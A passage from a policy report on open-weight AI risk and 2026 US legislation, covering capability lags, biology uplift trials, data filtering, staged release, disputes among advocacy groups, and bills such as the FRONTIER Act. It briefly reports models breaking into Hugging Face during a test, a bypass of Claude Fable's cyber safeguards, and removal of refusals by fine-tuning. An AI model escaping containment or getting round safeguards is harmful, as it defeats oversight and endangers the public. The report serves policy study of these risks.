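| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for the best American open model |
| Hacking, UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from methods too different to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But UK AISI, which used its own tests both times, found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on which questions are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

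All these estimates compare models that the public can use, so they leave out the stronger ones that companies haven't released. They also don't measure how dangerous any given ability is. For example, K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. Three months later, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This complicates Masnick's comparison with open-source software, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

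If open models stay six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, they will match the closed models of July 2026 in early 2027. The Hugging Face attack also involved a stronger unreleased model, so it may be longer before open models can match that attack.

### Novices in the laboratory

For biological weapons, the important question is whether a model helps someone do something they couldn't do with a search engine. In an early trial, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) reports no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But writing a plan is very different from carrying it out, and the models tested were much weaker than today's.

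Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks related to making a virus using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

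The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that it could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

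Models have improved a lot since then, and open ones may be less likely to refuse. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A refusal test doesn't measure how useful a model's help is, so it can't replace another laboratory trial.

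### Safeguards that survive modification

Since people can train away an open model's refusals, a developer may do better by keeping the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere, removed documents on dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, and performed about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

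The method has a serious gap because the filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get round the filter. The models were also tiny compared with K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that a more capable model might work out some of what the developer removed. Filtering may be less useful against hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has learned much of what an attacker needs.

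Still, the research supports the letter's claim that openness helps people develop safeguards, which Amodei had doubted. EleutherAI, a signatory, helped produce some of the best evidence on protecting open models. Thinking Machines adds that researchers needed direct access to open weights to discover how easily people can remove a model's refusals. Amodei himself pointed to similar work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

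### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access gradually. It describes these stages:

1. Trusted defenders use the model early, through the developer's servers, to find and fix weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on those servers to build better protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
4. The public uses it while the developer watches for misuse.
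5. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence from the other stages supports it.

A developer might skip a stage or stop before the last one. The company did not think its Inkling models needed every stage, because they were well behind the frontier. It had four outside organisations test them, and it trained versions that would comply with harmful requests to see what an attacker could get from them. These versions performed about as well as existing open models on the dangerous tasks, so the company published Inkling's weights.

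Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want common standards instead of leaving each developer to decide for itself. Government AI institutes would set risk thresholds and publish testing methods, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. The centre's researchers suggest in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might eventually offer some weights only to verified users.

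Early access to AI models has probably helped open-source projects already. In July the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. According to Uren's newsletter, people probably found them with AI, though this is unconfirmed, after Anthropic and OpenAI gave security researchers early access to their strongest models.

Open-source developers have several reasons to object. Someone has to choose the trusted defenders, and a volunteer who maintains important software may have no contacts at a large laboratory. Weights reserved for verified users would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, under which nobody needs permission. Hosted fine-tuning lets people adapt a model, but the host can change it or cut them off. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* complains that the US government and Anthropic had both recently shown this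 kind of power over access to frontier models. In June, according to The Next Web, a government export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and another model worldwide. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, but accepts that open weights also remove any means of keeping it from criminals.

Competition makes voluntary staging hard to sustain. Suppose two developers each finish an open model that is four months behind the frontier. One publishes immediately, while the other spends six months on the stages, so its model is ten months behind when it is released. By then, most users and any criminals will have chosen the first model. Thinking Machines says the stages must move quickly, but it has not yet said what evidence should allow a model to pass from one to the next.

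A law could make every developer follow the same steps. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before companies can offer them on the American market. This requirement would treat open and closed models alike and remove most of the commercial disadvantage of being careful. But people in the United States could still download models that foreign developers had published without testing, which is why Amodei thinks testing has to be global and include China.

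## 2023 to 2026: Disagreement about AI risk inside both communities

People who disagree about testing or restricting open models often disagree first about how dangerous AI is. Some think talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. Others accept the danger but consider openness the best defence against it. Still others think some models are too dangerous for developers to release at all. Digital-rights groups and open-source developers don't have a common view on this, and AI safety groups disagree among themselves about open weights.

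### Digital-rights and consumer groups

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations told the Senate that the most advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, asked for binding federal safety standards. Many signatories were AI safety groups, but the list also included Public Knowledge, which works for free expression and an open internet, and Demand Progress Action, a progressive group with a long record on internet freedom. EFF, the ACLU and CDT did not sign.

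EFF published its own advice the next day. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) remarked that "doomsday AI scenarios" were dominating the news, and asked legislators to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks". But they also wrote that lawmakers were right to be concerned about the recent security breaches at AI companies, and accepted that new legislation might close gaps in existing law. In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) again treated AI break-ins as a problem that long-established security practices can address.

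EFF's position has shifted modestly. Its earlier guidance compared a regulator that controls access to generative AI to a government that controls printing presses. In February 2026 EFF urged everyone to "cut through the hype" and listed harms such as biased decisions, price collusion and mass surveillance, but not mass casualties or loss of control. By September it was discussing what the law should require of companies that test dangerous models. EFF still worries more about the state than about the models. Guariglia (2026) told Congress in June that EFF's opposition to mass surveillance with generative AI was the baseline for all its other recommendations.

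Public Citizen, a consumer group, has moved further. In April 2023 it called for a pause in the release of generative AI because of what it called "automated harms" in a report (Stancil, 2023, *Experts demand 'pause' to artificial intelligence until regulations are imposed*). In July 2026 it warned Congress that a "more consequential" AI disaster could follow the Hugging Face incident (Public Citizen, 2026), and in September it signed the letter on existential risk. It gave the incident as a reason, so the incident seems to have changed the group's emphasis.

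The record for Public Knowledge and Demand Progress is harder to interpret. In June 2026, both opposed a draft federal AI bill and objected to preemption, the overriding of state laws. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) warned that the bill would stop states from enforcing their own safeguards. Public Knowledge then backed a revised bill with narrower preemption, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office. Neither group is known to have dismissed catastrophic risk before, so their signatures on the September letter may show a new priority rather than a new belief. The letter also asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal standards, so neither group had to give up what it had wanted in June.

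These differences haven't stopped the groups from working together. Less than seven weeks before the September letter, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed joint comments on a proposed federal policy about the accuracy of AI systems.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that talk of extinction was a distraction. They said the real threats were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and housing discrimination, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In *Making Sense of AI Dread*, Barrett (2026) makes a narrower complaint. He accuses chief executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of misdirection because they describe their technology as an existential threat while acting like passive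 witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. This is a fair criticism of the executives, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Barrett himself thought his neighbours' fear of self-improving machines was understandable.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

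That is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and have to choose which bill to finish. Supporters of the distraction theory could point to the EU's omnibus, which delayed the duties on hiring and policing systems but not the rules on the most powerful models, although the EU gave practical reasons for the delay.

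### Open-source developers

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known sceptic. In June 2023 he called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). At the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, he said that people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and compared limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press, according to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He was more worried that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control everyone's supply of information.

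LeCun doesn't expect human-level AI within two or three years. He thinks language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, and are inventive only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But hacking, one of the two dangers he plays down, is largely coding, and a computer can also check whether a break-in has worked. His exception therefore applies to hacking too, and would lead one to expect attacks like the one on Hugging Face. His argument is stronger for biology, where checking an answer takes a laboratory.

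Mozilla's tone has hardened since 2023, when its joint statement acknowledged that people could abuse open models. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 per cent of the money. He thinks these figures provide more context than "the entire AI safety conversation". They show who would gain from restrictions on open models, but not whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen.

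Researchers at Hugging Face have tended to worry about harms that AI is already causing. In her 2023 talk "AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think", Sasha Luccioni asked people to look at energy use, bias and artists' rights before existential risk. In a 2025 paper, she, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as they give agents more control. Many AI safety researchers would agree, though they would probably put more weight on the harm a capable agent might cause deliberately.

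EleutherAI takes catastrophic risk more seriously than most open-source organisations, and has worked on filtering dangerous biology out of training data to make open release safer. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, has instead campaigned alongside ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI. ControlAI says citizens have sent their representatives more than 195,000 messages supporting a ban.

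Some free-software developers reject generative AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, poor quality and ethical concerns such as energy use. The next month NetBSD, another free operating system, adopted a rule that presumes AI-generated code is tainted, because nobody can be sure who owns it. These developers might welcome a law that burdened AI companies, but they have no particular reason to support one aimed only at mass-casualty risks.

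No known survey asks open-source developers about catastrophic risk. The closest is Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 1,000 developers and technologists in March 2025. Of these, 44 per cent considered open-source AI a security risk and 48 per cent did not, while 86 per cent agreed that it serves the public's best interest. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent must have held both views. But respondents may have taken "security risk" to mean malicious software packages rather than weapons, and they were users of a programming website, not a sample of open-source maintainers. A May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla found that 79 per cent of developers who were adding AI features to their applications used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Developers can use models that worry them, so these figures do not measure concern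 about risk.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to develop a position that takes both catastrophe and concentrated power seriously. He published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. The people he thanked for comments included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

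Buterin agrees with Andreessen that most technology has made life better and that delaying it does harm. He also thinks AI may be an exception, because it could become more intelligent than people. But in a passage quoted by Unchained, he objects to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well. He would instead speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

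For biology, this means better ventilation, air filters, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. For computers, it means software with mathematically proven security, and for misinformation, tools that let the public add context to false claims. None of these depends on knowing who the attacker is or which model they used. An air filter, for example, removes a virus whatever its source, and installing one doesn't require reading anyone's messages. That makes Buterin's programme unusually easy for civil libertarians to accept. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay for combining ideas often thought to be in tension.

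The main weakness of Buterin's proposal is that its defenses could take too long to build. He takes encouragement from problems such as smog and the ozone hole, which people eventually reduced, but those problems grew over decades and left time to respond. A new pathogen might spread around the world in weeks, while refitting the ventilation of every school and office would take many years and a lot of public money. Filters and vaccines would also do little against a model that acted against its developer's wishes without using a pathogen.

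Buterin seems to have taken this seriously. In a follow-up in January 2025, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in as little as five years and called for liability and regulation as well as openness and protective technology, Bitcoinist reports. He suggested that if liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Under his proposal, industrial-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could not shut down a rival's chips while leaving an ally's running.

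This is a striking position for a critic of central control. The design deals quite well with favouritism and would not require monitoring what anyone computes. But it would give a few institutions a switch controlling the world's most important machines, and someone would have to ensure that every manufacturer built it in. The proposal does show that a person can distrust licensing boards and surveillance as much as Howard does and still conclude that defence alone may not be enough.

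### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

Open-source developers have also argued bitterly about what openness means. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The hardest question was whether developers must publish their training data. OSI decided that they must describe the data in detail but need not publish all of it, because the law often forbids sharing material such as patients' records. It feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a few specialised models.

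The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected that this erodes the meaning of "open source", because people can't fully study or rebuild a model without the data that shaped it. The Free Software Foundation likewise holds that a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data is. Meta, by contrast, complained that no single definition could suit such a complicated technology, and kept describing its Llama models as open source. The argument continues, and OpenUK's *Open Source Tools for AI* (2026) gives a section to "the Great Debate". The Open Source Initiative itself cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that a public model is not necessarily meaningfully open.

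People's positions in this dispute don't follow from their views on risk. LeCun is among the least worried about danger, yet Project Tapestry, the shared model he helped start, lets participants keep their data private and exchange only trained parameters. This arrangement would not satisfy the Conservancy. EleutherAI, which worries more about danger, published the training data for its Pythia models.

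Access to training data also matters to safety researchers. If a developer says it removed documents on dangerous biology before training, outsiders need the data itself, rather than a description of it, to check the claim. Auditors would therefore also find the data that the strictest advocates of software freedom want useful.

### The split among AI safety groups

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and describes himself as worried about superintelligence, wrote in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights. He knew of none that made restricting them a central aim, though a few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights.

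In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work, because he assumed anyone with the right algorithm could become a leading laboratory. But progress turned out to also require enormous computing power, so someone who downloads a model can use it but can't easily improve it. He now worries less about open models starting an AI takeover, since the best closed models would be about six months ahead and could help people prepare.

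He expects misuse but would not spend political effort on preventing it in advance. He argues that governments ignore approaching threats but react strongly once something happens, and that the first AI-assisted crimes will probably be small enough to survive. He thinks safety groups should save their influence for preventing a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would give no warning. He also thinks open weights may be one of the better ways for people to avoid becoming "corporate serfs".

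Alexander admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that the first serious attempt might come after models have become very dangerous. A ban after the first attack would also come too late for the models that people had already downloaded.

Others on the safety side want controls before release. Mark and Scher want licences. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish the weights of more capable models only after showing that the models are safe, and object to treating openness as a goal in itself. Some groups call for a general ban on superintelligence, which would apply to open and closed developers alike. The Future of Life Institute's statement of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, is one such call. The same institute organised the 2026 declaration against concentrated power, so a group can fear both dangerous models and the companies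 that control them. The Forethought researchers who study coups worry more than most about what insiders could do with a private model, but they also want tight security for weights.

### Why people in the same community disagree

Critics of the safety movement often cite its funding. Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The grant is evidence that a funder paid for coordinated messaging, but it doesn't establish whether the money changed the Center's views or the Center already agreed.

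Funding alone explains other cases poorly. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, but his defensive programme differs a good deal from the ban the institute now seeks. LeCun kept his opinion of existential risk after leaving Meta, which had a commercial reason to defend open models. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, and he says the company depends on the hypothesis that a different kind of AI will overtake language models (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). So he still has a commercial interest in the claim that language models are limited, though he may well have founded the company because he believed it.

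Institutional history explains more about EFF. EFF says it learned from encryption that regulators who focus on a use they dislike, such as hiding crimes, can do great damage to other uses, such as protecting dissidents. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen have spent decades asking governments to set safety standards for products, so asking for a standard for AI models is a small step. But history can't explain the changes that happened within a few months, after the incidents of summer 2026.

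Distrust of AI companies is too common to explain the division. Barrett distrusts the executives and so discounts their warnings. The signatories of the September letter distrust the same companies and conclude that the government must set binding rules. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* calls this "a scary time" for people concerned about data security and AI, and opposes a Senate proposal to limit technology companies' liability.

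Different forecasts are probably the main source of disagreement. EFF cited reports that stronger isolation and monitoring of the test could have prevented or limited the July break-in at Hugging Face, while the signatories of the September letter took that summer's incidents, including the break-in, as evidence that a catastrophe was possible. Both can be right about the break-in, since a company may be careless with a dangerous model. They differ over whether ordinary precautions will still contain a much more capable model. Someone who expects such a model in two years has much less time to find out than someone who, like LeCun, expects it much later.

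## June to December 2026: New bills and the search for terms both sides accept

In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI model using export controls, the kind of rule Daniel Bernstein had fought in the 1990s. Over the next six months, members of Congress proposed several bills that would give officials a more orderly way to stop a dangerous model. Safety groups and digital-rights groups both criticized these bills, often for different reasons.

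### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

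The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Several outlets attributed the decision to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this was analysis, not an official explanation.

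The order troubled even people who want stricter rules on frontier models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", did not say whether the decision was wise. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he objected that the government had improvised with powers never designed for AI and had given the company no due process. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the order fitted export law. Users of a hosted model receive its answers, not the model itself, and the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access alone does not count as a release.

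Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The episode also gave digital-rights groups a concrete reason to worry about surveillance. If a rule depends on users' nationality, a company must either check everyone's identity or shut down the service. Anthropic shut down the service, but a company with more time might have started asking users for passports.

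### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act shortly before the Fable order. It would have put much of the state frontier laws into federal law, covering developers with models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have needed a licensed auditor to assess every six months whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

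Bullock thought the audits in the federal draft would be much better than those Illinois requires. In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor, so he expected auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble. The federal draft would have let an agency license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of bad auditors. He still opposed the draft as written because its preemption clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. He expected courts to apply the clause to any law that a company could obey only by changing how it builds a model. That could include California's AB 2013 on training data and perhaps some laws about children and chatbots.

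Safety groups made the same complaint. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Public Knowledge and Demand Progress also opposed the draft, so safety and digital-rights groups were briefly on the same side over preemption.

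The draft did little about open weights beyond ordering some cybersecurity studies of open-source models, according to IAPP. It also ordered a study of how officials pressure AI companies over their products' output, a subject free-speech groups care about.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

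1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
2. A developer that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year.
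3. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also retain a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk.

Officials can't refuse to register a company that files its details and pays the fee, so registration is not a licence to publish. The bill also doesn't fine a company simply for rejecting an assessor's advice. But an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then order the company to stop using or offering the model.

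The new preemption clause has no expiry date but covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. AB 2013, which isn't about catastrophic risk, would probably survive, as would SB 53's whistleblower rules. States could keep their child-safety laws, including age verification. But California probably could not adopt the compulsory audits and wider incident reporting that Newsom had told his agencies to consider.

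The FRONTIER Act is fairly mild for open-weight developers. It doesn't require anyone to get permission to publish weights, and its security duty covers only unpublished weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers and later publishes the weights may have to reassess the risk and publish a new report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". That seems reasonable, since publishing the weights changes the risk.

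The Commerce Department can raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. This protects universities and start-ups from the gradual expansion of coverage that Mozilla feared under SB 1047, but it also means that dangerous models could fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The bill also excludes information only if people can already get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. This partly addresses the worry that each release makes the next one look harmless.

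### Later proposals in Congress

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a "duty of care", requiring AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would override state AI laws and let the government block some unsafe models, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that nobody had published a text by 14 September and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. One idea was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

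A duty of care could matter a great deal to open-weight developers because a court might ask, as it might have under SB 1047, whether publishing the weights was itself careless. The effect would depend largely on whether the senators limited the duty to what a developer knows and controls.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide "without deference"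 to the department or to outside evaluators.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

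Hashim sees the draft as an attempt by a company the government had targeted to protect itself. That is probably right, but a company punished without a hearing also has good reason to ask for a judge. The draft's court process is closer to what free-speech lawyers have traditionally wanted than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, allow emergency action when a model poses a serious and immediate danger, and let states pass stronger laws. Some critics on social media have said it would make developers get permission before publishing weights. This claim is unconfirmed. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026),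 mentions neither weights nor a licence, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's wording. If the claim proved correct, the bill would raise the problem of prior restraint and probably lose any chance of support from open-source developers.

Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim have their own bill, whose terms are also unconfirmed. In an interview published in October (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*), Schatz argued that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens.

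| Proposal | Who is covered | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Licensed auditors every six months for large developers | None | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Cybersecurity studies |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer developers | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest | Order from the Commerce Secretary | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Allowed, perhaps with a new report |
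| Senate talks | The most advanced models | Disputed | Government decision, open to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Self-certified evaluators | Court order | Similar to FRONTIER, and bars states from suspending models | No special rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models; no threshold announced | Required | Emergency authority | States may go further | Unconfirmed |

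### Three attempts at agreement

On 9 September, the safety group ARI and the digital-rights group CDT led a letter with 26 other organisations asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The administration had finished the framework in August but had shown it to only a few companies. In *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, Rocco calls the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment.

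The signatories included Public Citizen, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which had helped lead the opposition to SB 1047. They warned that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories while leaving open-source companies uninformed. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that this was already happening to some extent, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Another non-profit, Protect Democracy, had sued for the document under freedom-of-information law.

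The groups could agree on this request because it put a duty on the government but not on developers. Both supporters of stricter testing and opponents of any testing need to know what the officials are doing.

The letter to the Senate on catastrophic risk, sent a week later, asked for much more and had a narrower coalition behind it. It called for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the safety groups. CDT, which had just worked with ARI, did not sign, and neither did FIRE, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EFF or the ACLU.

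Those groups may have had many reasons for not signing the letter, and some may never have been invited to. But the text would have given them several reasons to worry. The ARI letter did not explain whether a binding standard could forbid the release of weights, or what a company could do if officials applied a standard unfairly. It also recommended that Congress consider more safety requirements for children's chatbots, the subject on which EFF and the safety groups disagree most openly. A sentence protecting the publication of less capable models and another guaranteeing court review might have made the letter easier to sign without weakening its main demand much.

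EFF's advice to lawmakers the next day was much narrower. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues focused on tests and tasks very likely to cause harm, and on long-established precautions such as isolating a system and monitoring it.

This approach avoids most of EFF's usual objections. A company required to keep a hacking test off the internet could still publish whatever it likes, and would have to monitor only its own experiment, not its customers. The rule would also apply directly to the kind of incident that SB 53 missed in July. It would not help much if someone used a published model to make a pathogen, and EFF did not offer it for that purpose.

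Safety groups could accept such a rule as a useful first step, and parts of it are already in other proposals. The FRONTIER Act makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt. Hashim, who disliked most of Anthropic's draft, praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

### Safeguards for an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on how an emergency order would work. Suppose the Commerce Secretary serves an order on a developer on 1 March:

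1. **1 March.** The Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. **By 11 March.** The developer can ask for a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it, but the Secretary also chooses who conducts the hearing.
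3. **By 10 April.** If the developer waited until the last day to ask, the Secretary must decide by now.
4. **By 15 April.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order and written findings.
5. **Up to 90 days later.** The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings. There is no limit on the number of renewals.

Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. These penalties are much harsher than those in the state laws, so the details of the process matter.

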